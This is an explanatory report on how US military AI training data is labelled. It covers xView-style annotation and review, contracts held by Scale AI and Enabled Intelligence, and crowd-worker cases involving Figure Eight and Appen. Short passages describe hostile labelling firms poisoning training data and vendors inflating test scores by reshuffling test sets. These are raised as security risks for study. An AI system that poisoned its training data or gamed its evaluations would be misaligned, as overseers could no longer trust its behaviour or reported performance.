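# Security and Integrity of Outsourced Data Labelling for Military AI

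## How military data is labelled for training AI

Data labelling, or annotation, means adding to raw data the answers that a computer model should learn to give. A label might be a box around a vehicle in a photograph, with the word "truck". Armed forces use models trained on labelled data to find objects in satellite and drone imagery, sort radio and radar signals, and process speech and text. They buy much of the labelling from commercial firms, whose annotators may be employees, contractors or strangers paid a few cents a task over the internet. Outsourcing therefore raises concerns about who sees the data and whether the labels are correct.

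Most of these models are supervised, which means they learn from examples that come with answers, called labels. In training, the model guesses the label for an example, and a program measures how far the guess is from the actual label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess slightly closer. This repeats over thousands or millions of examples. The model learns what a truck is only from the labels, so if annotators label every bus as a truck, it will learn to classify buses as trucks. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) compares labelling to the website puzzles in which visitors prove they are not robots by picking out the squares with a motorcycle. Military annotators do similar work all day, but the object they are marking may be a missile launcher.

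The form of a label depends on the data. An image label is usually a rectangle, stored as four numbers and a class name. Rectangles are quick to draw but crude. *COFGA* (2021), a paper on classifying objects in aerial images, notes that each box also includes pixels outside the object and that neighbouring boxes overlap in crowded scenes. For a signal, the label might be the type of emitter, such as the name of the radar that sent a series of pulses, which few people can check by looking at the recording. Speech is labelled with a transcript or a translation. For a chatbot, the label is often a rating of an answer, which is the annotator's judgement rather than a fact such as what an image shows.

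### Maven, NGA and the reasons for buying labels

Much of the American record concerns one programme and one agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. NGA (2025) describes itself as both an intelligence agency and a combat support agency, and its customers range from the White House to disaster responders. Some of its images look like ordinary photographs, but others come from infrared sensors or radar, and annotators cannot interpret those from everyday visual experience alone.

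Maven is a military programme that uses AI to find objects of interest in surveillance imagery. The Department of Defense memo that founded it in April 2017 prioritised drone video from the campaign against ISIS, and its first listed task was to "organize a data-labeling effort". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan called Maven a "pilot project" for AI across the rest of the department (quoted in Allen, 2017). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, which also credits the programme with millions of labels.

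The Maven Smart System, a related software product from Palantir, puts detections and other intelligence on one shared map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a March 2026 memo ordered the system's administration to move from NGA to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Harper also reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. People are still involved between a detection and a strike, but a wrong label can now reach many more of them.

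Militaries don't have their own analysts do the labelling mainly because there is too much data. Maven was created because analysts could not keep up with the video, according to Air University's *Project Maven industry day pursues artificial intelligence for DoD challenges*, and NGA expects that its data may triple over five to ten years. Drawing training boxes also takes analysts away from analysis. Speed matters too, as Maven's founders wanted working algorithms in the field within about eight months. For speech and text, a government may employ only a handful of people who speak the language.

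Agencies openly admit that they struggle with labelling, according to Washington Technology's *WT 360*. NGA has a labelling contract, Sequoia, with a ceiling of $708 million. NGA (2024) listed natural language processing alongside the detection and tracking of objects when it announced the contract. The demand also extends beyond imagery. *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, 2026) describes an Air Force search for companies that can use AI to tag medical, air power and planning data.

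### One satellite image, from selection to test set

DefenseScoop notes that the offices that share Maven have said little about it since they divided the work around 2022. The labelling process is easier to see in a public dataset. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team from NGA, the Pentagon's innovation unit and the satellite company DigitalGlobe labelled about a million objects in commercial satellite images. A classified project would add security measures but has to follow much the same steps.

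Before annotators draw any boxes, someone has to choose the object classes and the images. The xView team chose 60 classes from a longer list and grouped most of them under seven parents, such as "truck" and "maritime vessel". They took the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from open databases, checked that satellite images covered them, and inspected the images by eye to confirm that they contained the right kinds of object. Where they had several images of one place, they could pick one for its snow or cloud. In a military project, government staff or the imagery supplier would normally make these choices, and they see the whole image, its location and date, and often the reason for the interest. They can change the range of places and conditions the model is trained on. A model that has never been trained on images of a port under snow may do badly there, however careful the annotators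 were.

The next step is to write the labelling guide, the list of classes and rules that annotators follow. Annotators for xView had to box every object unless less than about 20 per cent of it was visible, draw the box tightly, and label each building in a cluster separately. They used a specific class, such as "pickup truck", when they were sure of it, and a general one, such as "truck", when they were not. Writing a guide requires only a few sample images, but the guide may be as sensitive as the images themselves, because anyone who reads the list of classes learns what the customer is looking for. The rules also strongly affect the training data. If the xView threshold were raised from 20 to 50 per cent, vehicles more than half hidden under trees would go unlabelled, even if every annotator followed the guide correctly.

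The image is then cut into tasks. The xView team used a grid to cut each area into tiles of one square kilometre, each about 3,000 pixels on a side, which kept workers on a small patch and let the team track what they had finished. Tiling also limits what one annotator learns, though perhaps not by much, since a square kilometre can hold a good part of an airfield and some image files carry their own coordinates. But the firm's project managers and system administrators hold the complete set, and they can drop a tile, send it to the wrong people or mark it as done.

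The xView annotators worked in a single facility and labelled one general category at a time. Their training sessions showed them correct and incorrect labels for all 60 classes, and they could message the dataset team with questions such as what separates a "facility" from a "building". Labelling is slow. For *iSAID* (2019), an aerial dataset whose annotators traced the outline of each object, training took about four hours and each image took about three and a half. At that pace, one person working full time would need nearly two years to label a thousand images. An annotator sees the whole tile for long enough to remember it, and can misname an object, misplace a box or omit an object. Omissions are the hardest to notice afterwards because the file records only the boxes that annotators drew.

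The xView labels went through three layers of review. Annotators took turns checking one another's work. Supervisors looked for duplicates, boxes that extended past the edge of the tile, and unfinished tiles. Finally, experts, including professional imagery analysts, labelled a small sample themselves and compared it with the annotators' work. Reviewers generally see more tiles than annotators, and their corrections replace the original labels, so one careless or hostile reviewer can do more damage than one annotator.

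Annotators sometimes disagree, and the simplest way to settle on a label is to vote. *MLRSNet* (2020), a dataset in which labels describe whole scenes, had 20 further annotators pick from 46 categories and gathered more votes for the kinds of image that people found harder. Each extra vote means that another person sees the image. xView sent difficult tiles to Tomnod, an additional crowdsourcing platform, so the hardest images went to the widest audience. This does no harm with commercial imagery, but in a secret collection the hardest tiles may well be the most important ones.

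The firm then delivers the labels. Lam and colleagues ran their expert check when the dataset was 10, 40, 70 and 100 per cent complete, and sent failed batches back for repair. The engineers who move the files between firm and customer can open all of them. Label files are small and easy to edit, so a person with write access could change thousands of class names without altering any images. NGA plans a common platform for managing labels, models and detections, which should make label files easier to track but will also concentrate all three in one place.

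Finally, engineers working for the customer or the firm that builds the model divide the data into sets for training and testing. In xView, 59.2 per cent of the objects went into the training set, 20.0 per cent into the test set and 20.8 per cent into a validation set, which developers use to tune a model during development. Whoever divides the data sees all of it and chooses what the model is tested on. Moving difficult tiles out of the test set raises the model's score without improving the model. Labelling continues after this stage because models need retraining as the world changes. NGA is also trying to turn its analysts' routine observations into labels.

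### Recall, precision and ground truth

Recall and precision measure how well a model detects objects. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a tile shows 20 vehicles, and the model draws 18 boxes, 15 on vehicles and three on sheds. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, because it missed five vehicles. Its precision is 15 out of 18, or 83 per cent, because three of its detections were false alarms.

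That calculation works only if the tester knows there are 20 vehicles. The tester compares the model's boxes with the ground truth, meaning the labels that the project treats as correct, whether or not they are. Suppose four of the vehicles are under netting and the annotators missed them, so the ground truth contains only 16. If the model missed the same four, which is quite likely if it learned from the same annotators' labels, its measured recall is 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent, even though it has found no more vehicles than before. If it had found two of the hidden four, the test would have counted both as false alarms.

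The same two measures can be used to grade annotators. In the xView expert check, a batch passed if it had a recall of at least 0.95 and a precision of at least 0.75 against the experts' labels. Annotators therefore had to find nearly everything the experts found, but up to a quarter of their boxes could match none of the experts' boxes. Two boxes matched if the area they shared was at least half the total area they covered together. This standard is hard to meet for small objects. The smallest in xView are about ten pixels across, and a ten-pixel square drawn four pixels to one side scores only 0.43, although the error on the ground is little more than a metre. The experts labelled six tiles in each of four batches, a total of 24 square kilometres out of more than 1,400.

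### Keeping data secret and getting labels right

In security terms, the two concerns are confidentiality, which means that outsiders do not learn what the data shows, and integrity, which here means that the labels are right and stay right. Confidentiality also affects which computers can be used. At the conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon official said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

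Confidentiality and label accuracy can fail independently. An annotator who photographs the screen and sells the picture has broken confidentiality, even if every label is correct. The reverse case gets less attention. A wholly domestic workforce with security clearances can protect every image and still produce bad labels, because clearances are based on whether people can be trusted with secrets, not whether they can tell a fuel truck from a rocket launcher at 30 centimetres per pixel. The xView annotators had training, detailed rules, a shared workplace and direct contact with the team, and they still sometimes drew one box around a group of buildings. Vetting annotators also doesn't make it easier to separate combatants from non-combatants, which Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters in 2024 is among the hardest things in targeting.

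The two aims also conflict. Small tiles without coordinates reveal less, but they also remove context that an annotator needs. A long vehicle beside a railway yard is probably a lorry, for example, but the same shape in a forest clearing may not be. Adding reviewers should catch more mistakes, but it also increases the number of people who see the image.

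## The firms that hold the contracts

Two American companies hold the biggest public contracts for labelling US military data. Scale AI, a San Francisco firm, labels data for the Pentagon and sells it software for building, testing and using AI models. Enabled Intelligence, a much smaller firm in Falls Church, Virginia, won NGA's Sequoia contract in 2025, beating Scale.

The sums in the news are mostly contract ceilings, the most that the government may spend. The amount obligated, which the government has legally committed to pay, is a better guide to actual spending. The two can differ greatly. One of Scale's agreements had a ceiling of $249 million, but more than three years later it had brought the company no money.

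### Scale AI's contracts since 2020

Scale's first defence contract came from the Army Research Laboratory in September 2020. The Army had invited bids online and received one. HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, an entry in a commercial database of federal records, lists the contract's initial value as $90.9 million. The Pentagon's announcement described research into methods for producing "high-quality annotated datasets".

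The official description of the Army contract makes it look like basic research and doesn't mention Maven. In *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation, Jeans and Cai report that Scale's first contract with the Department of Defense was for work on Maven, which needed a new labelling supplier. They describe a 2020 deal worth around $100 million over four years, which is almost certainly the Army contract. Their sources said that the department had asked Scale to apply, which would explain the single bid, and one said that officials "held their hand through the process". The department told Forbes that it follows acquisition rules, but declined to discuss the negotiations.

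NGA took over Maven's imagery work while that contract was still running. In July 2024 it gave Scale a one-year "bridge" contract, which keeps an existing supplier working while an agency prepares a longer-term contract. NGA's *Contract Announcements* list it as a $24 million contract for labels for Maven. It is the clearest example of a Scale defence contract solely for labelling.

The $249 million agreement, by contrast, was for testing. Scale announced it in January 2022, and Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI wins JAIC BPA* shows that Scale was to develop ways to test and evaluate AI systems. The Pentagon's AI office at the time, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), had made the same kind of agreement with 79 vendors. GovCon Wire's *JAIC Announces Selection of 79 Vendors for AI Test & Evaluation BPA* (2022) counts 35 large companies and 44 small ones, and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's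 AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* reports that each contract could be worth up to $15 million. Jeans and Cai call Scale's announcement misleading because it didn't mention the other companies. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the entry for this agreement, still showed no money obligated to Scale in April 2025.

Scale's next large Army award came in August 2025, with a ceiling of $99.5 million over five years. This time 11 companies bid, according to HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011*. The contract is much broader than the one from 2020. Scale AI (2025) lists image labelling, dataset creation for generative AI, model development, testing and evaluation, three software products and engineering help. Neither Scale nor the Army has said how much of the ceiling is for labelling.

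A month later Scale signed a five-year agreement with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, with a ceiling of $100 million. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment to supply "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*. The agreement followed two and a half years of prototypes, writes Scale's head of defence, Kathryn Harris. Harris (2025), in *From Prototype to Production*, describes three products:

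- Data Engine is the labelling part. It combines annotators with software for preparing data and building models that recognise objects.
- The GenAI Platform is software with which government staff can adapt, test and deploy generative models on classified networks.
- Donovan is a finished application that helps analysts and planners search large amounts of text and make decisions.

In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its agreement with Scale AI to $500 million. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, writes that any part of the department can order any Scale product under the agreement without a new competition. Prices are fixed in advance and fall with volume, and the AI office pays part of the bill. Customers already included parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg (*Meta-Backed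 Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal. Orders may therefore have come close to $100 million in eight months, but Scale's announcement gives no total.

| Scale AI contract | Ceiling or value | Money on record | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, 2020 | $90.9m at award, later up to $110.2m | $105.6m obligated by its end in 2024 | Labelling, almost certainly for Maven |
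| JAIC, 2022 | $249m, shared with other vendors | $0 obligated to Scale by April 2025 | Testing and evaluation |
| NGA bridge, 2024 | $24m | Value only | Labelling for Maven |
| Army research, 2025 | $99.5m | $2.3m obligated by September 2025 | Labelling, models, testing, software |
| Pentagon AI office, 2025 | $100m, raised to $500m in 2026 | First project of $40.7m, no public total | Labelling, software, testing, deployment |

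The headline figures add up to more than $960 million. Recorded obligations total about $108 million, nearly all from the 2020 contract. The true total is certainly higher, because the records stop in 2025 and don't cover the bridge contract or the agreement with the AI office.

Scale's own descriptions of its defence work also warrant some caution. In 2023 the company announced that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps would use Donovan for "critical use cases". According to Jeans and Cai's sources, a colonel in the corps then told Scale's executives that they had overstated the partnership and that the Army had not approved Donovan for such uses. Scale stands by its announcement.

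### Sequoia and Enabled Intelligence

NGA opened the competition for Sequoia in September 2024. Any company could bid in principle, but NGA posted the full request only on a classified website, according to HigherGov's *SEQUOIA (Formerly known as AI/ML Data Labeling)* (2024). A firm needed a classified email address and account to read it. Bidders first gave an oral presentation and then wrote a proposal.

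On 25 September 2025 NGA awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence alone, with a ceiling of $708.3 million. The news came out only in November, after a government shutdown. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* gives the term as three years with one four-year option, so NGA can leave after the third year without breaking the contract.

Bloomberg's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that Scale was among the losing bidders. Scale said in Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI* that it was proud of its four years on the programme and that its public sector business did not depend on one award. NGA gave no reasons for the choice in its announcement. Press coverage mentions no formal protest by a losing bidder.

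Enabled Intelligence was founded in 2020 and specialises in labelling for classified systems. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, had seen AI projects stall at the research institute SRI International because they lacked accurate labels. The company does all its labelling in-house, and about 60 per cent of its employees identify as neurodivergent. Kant says many of these employees are unusually good at detailed visual work, and the company employs an occupational coach for staff on the autism spectrum.

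Enabled Intelligence was very small when it won the NGA award. Kant told the Observer in November 2025 that the company had more than 130 employees, but that it had waited for the award before hiring, then doubled its staff in the last week of October and again by early November. If the 130 includes those recruits, the company had about 35 people when NGA picked it. Scale had more than 1,100 full-time employees that November, according to TBPN Digest's *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025).

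Enabled Intelligence has larger partners on Sequoia. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* (2025) names the arms company BAE Systems, the satellite company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and Whiteboard Federal, among others. The public announcements don't describe each partner's role.

Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had 150 employees in Virginia and 30,000 square feet of offices, some of it new secure space. Spread over seven years, Sequoia's ceiling would allow about $100 million a year, or more than $650,000 for each of those employees, so spending is unlikely to be near the ceiling. By comparison, NGA paid Scale $24 million for a year of Maven labels under the bridge contract. NGA's public list, which runs to January 2026,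 includes no orders under Sequoia, so actual spending is unknown.

Sequoia is closely tied to Maven, but NGA officials told Breaking Defense that its labels will also go to other NGA directorates, the rest of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. They said it is the largest US government labelling project so far. Kant's examples range from aircraft and other military equipment to coastlines and wildfire damage.

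Enabled Intelligence's labels can also reach the military through Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *Palantir partners with data-labeling startup to improve accuracy of AI models* describes how federal users of Palantir's Foundry software can send data directly to Enabled Intelligence's annotators and receive the labelled data in the same software. Kant gave the example of Houthi fighters attacking with a small commercial drone that Maven's models had never been trained on. Enabled Intelligence has since also partnered with the AI firm Seekr, and Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, connects that partnership to NGA and defence programmes.

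### Meta's investment and the TikTok dispute

In June 2025, between the bridge contract and the decision on Sequoia, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in a deal that Gülen (2025) values at $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to become Meta's chief AI officer, and Jason Droege, Scale's head of strategy, took over.

OpenAI and Google, two of Scale's biggest customers, then phased out their work with the company, according to press reports cited in OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. In July Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14 per cent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Losing these customers was probably only part of the reason. In a memo to staff, Droege mentioned "shifts in market demand", but also admitted that Scale had expanded its labelling business too fast and had too many layers of management.

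Meta's competitors had an obvious reason to leave Scale, because a labelling firm learns what its customers are trying to teach their models. Max Fenkell of Scale makes nearly the same point in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026), where he writes that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it. Military labelling orders also reveal the customer's priorities. But Meta is American, so its stake in Scale doesn't raise the issue of foreign ownership, and there is no public evidence that Meta has seen any of Scale's defence work.

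The financial risk to the Pentagon may be greater. Scale's revenue was running at about $750 million a year in late 2023, according to Jeans and Cai, while its public government contracts had brought in $90 million in total since 2020. The military was a minor customer of a firm that depended on orders from AI companies, so a downturn in that market could have disrupted defence work even if the defence contracts were going well. That doesn't seem to have happened so far. Within three months of the Meta deal, Scale had signed both of its large 2025 defence agreements.

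The dispute over TikTok began earlier, in autumn 2022, when Wang wanted Scale to supply TikTok with insights for its advertisers. The pilot was worth less than $1 million, but Wang thought a full contract could be worth far more. Three people with direct knowledge told Forbes that other leaders at Scale objected. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, the app was under a US national security review, and some executives feared that Scale would lose government work because of the deal. Wang went ahead. Scale withdrew less than a month into the partnership, after Forbes reported that ByteDance planned to track American citizens through the app.

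Nobody in the Forbes report alleges that military data reached TikTok, and Wang says that "no data or money was ever exchanged". The episode is better evidence about Scale's judgement than about its security. Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, told Forbes that Scale had "averted a catastrophe" by backing out, but the company had overruled its own staff and then withdrew after bad press about its customer.

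Scale now presents itself as strict on China. Fenkell wrote on 5 December 2026 that the company has long refused to train models for Chinese labs or sell them data, and has lost revenue by doing so. He was responding partly to two House committees, which in November had recommended that Congress examine such sales by American data companies. It isn't clear that this policy would have stopped the TikTok pilot, which involved advice for advertisers rather than training data for an AI lab.

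### What can go wrong with so few suppliers

Labelling may stop if a dominant supplier goes bankrupt, loses its security approval after a leak, or loses interest in government work. Models already in use would continue to run, but they would not be trained on new equipment such as Kant's Houthi drone. Finding a replacement would take time, since NGA needed a year to go from its request for proposals to an award. The new firm would then have to hire cleared annotators and train them on the labelling guide.

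Even a planned change of contractor can be awkward, as with the switch from Scale to Enabled Intelligence. Scale's bridge contract was due to end in late July 2025. NGA chose Enabled Intelligence two months later, and the company began its big round of hiring a month after that. NGA's list shows no extension of the bridge contract, though NGA may have extended it without an announcement.

As a fallback, NGA could in principle return to Scale, its old supplier, without a new competition, because any part of the Department of Defense can order from Scale under the 2025 agreement. That depends on Scale keeping enough trained annotators. Harris writes that Scale's centre in St. Louis still labels ordinary, infrared and radar imagery for defence customers.

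Relying on one firm can also spread the same mistake to many models. Suppose five programmes each train a model to find aircraft, and any labelling firm has a one in ten chance of adopting a bad rule, such as labelling inflatable decoys as real aircraft. If the programmes use five firms that work independently, the chance that all five models learn the bad rule is one in 100,000. If they share one firm, either all five models learn it or none do, so the chance is one in ten. The average number of bad models is 0.5 in both cases.

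That makes the mistake harder to notice. When models come from separate sources and one detects aircraft where another detects nothing, an analyst has a reason to look again. Models with the same flaw produce the same error, which looks like confirmation. Sequoia makes this more likely because one contract supplies labels to so many programmes. However, the calculation overstates the benefit of having several firms, since their mistakes would not be fully independent. If NGA writes the bad rule into its guide, every vendor will follow it. A single firm also has one advantage, since only one workforce has to correct the error once someone finds it.

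A firm that both labels data and tests models may be grading its own work. If its annotators make the same error in the training set and the test set, the error won't show up in the score, even if everyone is honest. The firm also has a commercial incentive to play down a model's poor performance, because reporting it may mean criticising its own labels or risking the next order.

Scale's services cover almost the whole process. Software Engineering Daily's *Scale AI* (2026) notes that the company supplied human-labelled data for many of the leading AI models before it began to build applications and agents for large companies. Its 2025 Army contract covers labelling, model development and testing. Shuowen Hu, an Army Research Laboratory engineer whom Harris quotes, says that fast labelling supports the laboratory's "model training and evaluation" for aided target recognition, software that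 picks out likely targets for a person to check. Under the Pentagon agreement, a unit can buy labels, a platform for testing generative models and a finished application from Scale. None of this proves that Scale has tested a model trained on its own labels, which would be a conflict of interest, or that it has ever inflated a score. Enabled Intelligence could face the same conflict, since Data Center Knowledge describes its business as labelling, training and testing.

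The 2022 agreement with 79 vendors comes closest to a public safeguard. JAIC said it would help develop independent ways for the whole government to buy testing, and with so many vendors an office could easily hire one firm to test a model that another had worked on. But JAIC's announcement included no requirement to do this. In announcing its newer agreements, Scale promises AI that is reliable and "auditable" but mentions no rule separating its labelling from its testing. The contracts are not public and may contain such a rule.

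### The case for few vendors

NGA said from the start that Sequoia would have a single winner but did not explain why. The main advantage of using one firm is consistency. Even a detailed labelling guide leaves room for interpretation, and two firms might differ on whether a vehicle under trees is 20 per cent visible or what counts as a "facility". A model trained on both sets of labels would then get contradictory examples. Within one company, annotators can share training sessions, supervisors and a record of past decisions on difficult cases.

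Secrecy also favours a small number of firms. Each additional vendor for classified work needs cleared staff, secure rooms and approved computers, and gives more people access to the images. Firms struggle to cover these costs without a large contract. Enabled Intelligence delayed its hiring until it had won the Sequoia contract, and a firm with a fifth of that work might never have hired. Using one supplier also means the government needs only one set of negotiations and one technical connection to its systems. The Pentagon gets a volume discount from Scale.

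These arguments are strongest for training data, where the work is large and repetitive, and much weaker for test data, where a useful check can be small, as the experts' check of xView was. NGA could keep a single main supplier and have a second firm or its own analysts label the test sets separately. That would add some cost and let a few more people see the images, but a mistake by the main supplier would be less likely to appear in both the model and the test. If the main supplier failed, NGA would also have a second group of people who already knew the labelling guide.

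## Crowd workers and foreign labour

Enabled Intelligence labels everything in-house, but other firms that have worked for the US military pass work to crowd workers, who sign up on a website and earn money by the task, often from abroad. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, according to AFP. Reporters have documented two military cases in some detail: the labelling of Maven images through a platform called Figure Eight, and the sale of speech data by an Australian company, Appen. The concern in both cases is that the customer and the workers knew almost nothing about each other, although nobody alleges that a crowd worker leaked or sabotaged anything.

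### How a platform hides each side from the other

The customer uploads its data and a labelling guide to a crowd platform, which splits the data into small tasks. The platform sends each task to workers with the right qualifications, such as knowing a language or scoring well on a test. A worker reads the instructions, labels a few images or transcribes a recording, and moves on to the next task, which may come from a different customer. The platform checks the answers, combines them and sends the customer a single file.

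The platforms keep customers' names confidential. Scale AI has said it set up its crowd platform Remotasks separately to protect customers' confidentiality. Projects often have nicknames. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes one called "Spoofy Doo", which paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage for an unnamed client. Workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Appen's terms of use forbid them to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups.

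A military customer benefits when workers don't know whose images they are labelling. The workers can't reveal the customer's identity, and a hostile worker has no obvious way to pick out the tasks worth stealing or spoiling. But the customer also knows less about the workers, especially if the platform hires through subcontractors. Casilli has met people at big companies who don't know how many workers they have, according to an interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A customer of such a company would struggle to find out whether someone labelling images of an airfield lives near it.

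Workers can also guess more than the customer intends. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls labelling satellite and aerial images on Amazon's crowd platform, Mechanical Turk, for a customer called GeoHIVE. She began in late 2016 with cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises. Several years later she was given a task marking border crossings, with examples of footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a sandy desert. The instructions didn't include the location or the reason for the task. The work paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images.

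Kauffman stopped after a few sets and looked up GeoHIVE. It belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Maxar Intelligence is now called Vantor and is a partner of Enabled Intelligence. Kauffman never learned who used her labels, so her story doesn't prove that her work was military. But from a few tasks and some searching, she knew what the customer was looking for, in what sort of terrain, and which company was asking for the labels.

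### Figure Eight and Maven

Google, an early contractor on Maven, sent raw images and labelling instructions to a crowd platform called CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight) in October 2017, shortly after signing the deal. The Intercept reported this in 2019 from internal emails. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area repeatedly so analysts can follow movement across it. Crowd workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects so Google's model could learn to tell them apart. The work began to show results over the following month, as engineers improved the instructions. According to leaked documents, the aim was to let an official "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles.

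Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role at a trade show in September 2018. He said the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military, and that most customers chose to stay anonymous. Former workers also said they usually got a reason for the task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data.

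Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, as well as in the United States. The Intercept doesn't report which countries' workers labelled the Maven images. Crowd platforms can limit a job to certain countries, so it is possible that no Russians saw the images, but many may have. The Intercept also doesn't suggest that the images were classified. If they weren't, the labelling instructions may have been the most sensitive thing Google gave the crowd.

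After Google's employees found out about Maven, several resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers, but this is weak evidence that they didn't mind, since the platform had not told them which tasks were for Maven. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still labelling for the programme, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which didn't reply.

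### Appen's military contracts

Appen, which bought Figure Eight in 2019, says it has a workforce of about a million people. In February 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of Appen's defence work, which the Pulitzer Center also published as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The reporters had seen contracts worth $17 million, or little more than $1 million a year, that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020, all for language projects. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, puts Appen's 2024 revenue at about $234 million.

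In the best-known of these jobs, which was also one of the smallest, Appen received $145,000 for work linked to the Rivet Joint, an Air Force plane that can intercept communications and radar signals from 150 miles away. The work was for Big Safari, a secretive unit that installs the planes' technology. It appears to have been one of three subcontracts, worth $287,500 in total, under which Appen supplied language data for a "tactical language interpreter" between 2015 and 2017. The reporters found one other reference to that system, in a veterans' newsletter, which described AI that would "streamline voice data processing". They could not establish whether Appen's data helped to process real intercepts, test a new capability or train the crew. One military unit answered their request for records with 720 fully redacted pages.

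Two other contracts mentioned Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcripts, for building speech recognition systems. The other was for Air Force research into "speech and audio exploitation technologies" for military use. The Bureau saw no evidence connecting either contract with the Rivet Joint. Former Appen managers said that sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so the company looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. Nearly 3 million Somalis live there, more than 300,000 of them in refugee camps.

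One of the workers Appen hired was a man whom the reporters call Ismail. He had left Somalia as a child, and he worked for the company from the Kakuma refugee camp at various points between 2015 and 2018. He transcribed and translated short recordings, some from news reports or public meetings, and sometimes had to play a muffled sentence three or four times. The clips came in no order, so one might be of someone in a market and the next of someone saying that the city wasn't safe. The platform hid even the project manager's name, and Ismail and his friends asked each other what the work was about. US forces have been fighting in Somalia since at least 2007 and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

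The investigation did not show that Ismail's tasks, or those of any other worker interviewed, went to the military. The Bureau says so in the text, though it is less careful in the headline, and Kauffman and Dias both later wrote as if the link were proven. The contracts show that Appen sold Somali speech data to the military, and the managers' accounts show that it hired Somali speakers in Kenya. It is unknown whether those speakers worked on the data sold to the military. Nine former managers told the reporters that the company closely guarded the details of its military projects, so Appen's own staff may not know. Appen didn't respond to the Bureau's questions.

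The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language datasets, lists several that Appen built for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's Babel programme sought to develop speech recognition quickly for any language, so that users could search large amounts of recorded speech for keywords. For Babel, Appen collected about 350 hours of Swahili telephone speech in the Nairobi dialect between 2012 and 2014 (Andresen, Bills et al., *IARPA Babel Swahili Language Pack IARPA-babel202b-v1.0d*, 2017). It also built an Amharic dataset (Bills, *IARPA Babel Amharic Language Pack IARPA-babel307b-v1.0b*, 2019).

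A later IARPA programme, MATERIAL, aimed to find foreign-language speech and text using English search terms. Appen's *MATERIAL Farsi-English Language Pack* (2024) contains about 70 hours of Farsi recordings, some from Greater Tehran. *MATERIAL Somali-English Language Pack* (Abdi, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes about 80 hours of Somali recordings, of which Appen transcribed only about eight.

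The catalogue publicly names both Appen and the intelligence programme, and commercial companies can license the recordings. It does not show that the Somali set is the database in the military contract. But it does show that much of the language data the US government buys may be harmless to expose, because it consists of ordinary telephone calls recorded for a dataset. Sending a real intercept to a crowd worker would be much riskier.

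### What a foreign annotator could do

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, gives the fullest statement of the security concern in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), which is addressed to the Commerce Department's export control bureau and describes three risks. First, foreign investors in American labelling firms could gain access to valuable data and to AI labs' trade secrets. Second, American developers could come to depend on labelling firms controlled by a rival country, and those firms could withhold data or poison it by inserting wrong information into the training set. Third, such firms could come to dominate the world market, leaving the United States with little knowledge of how others train their models.

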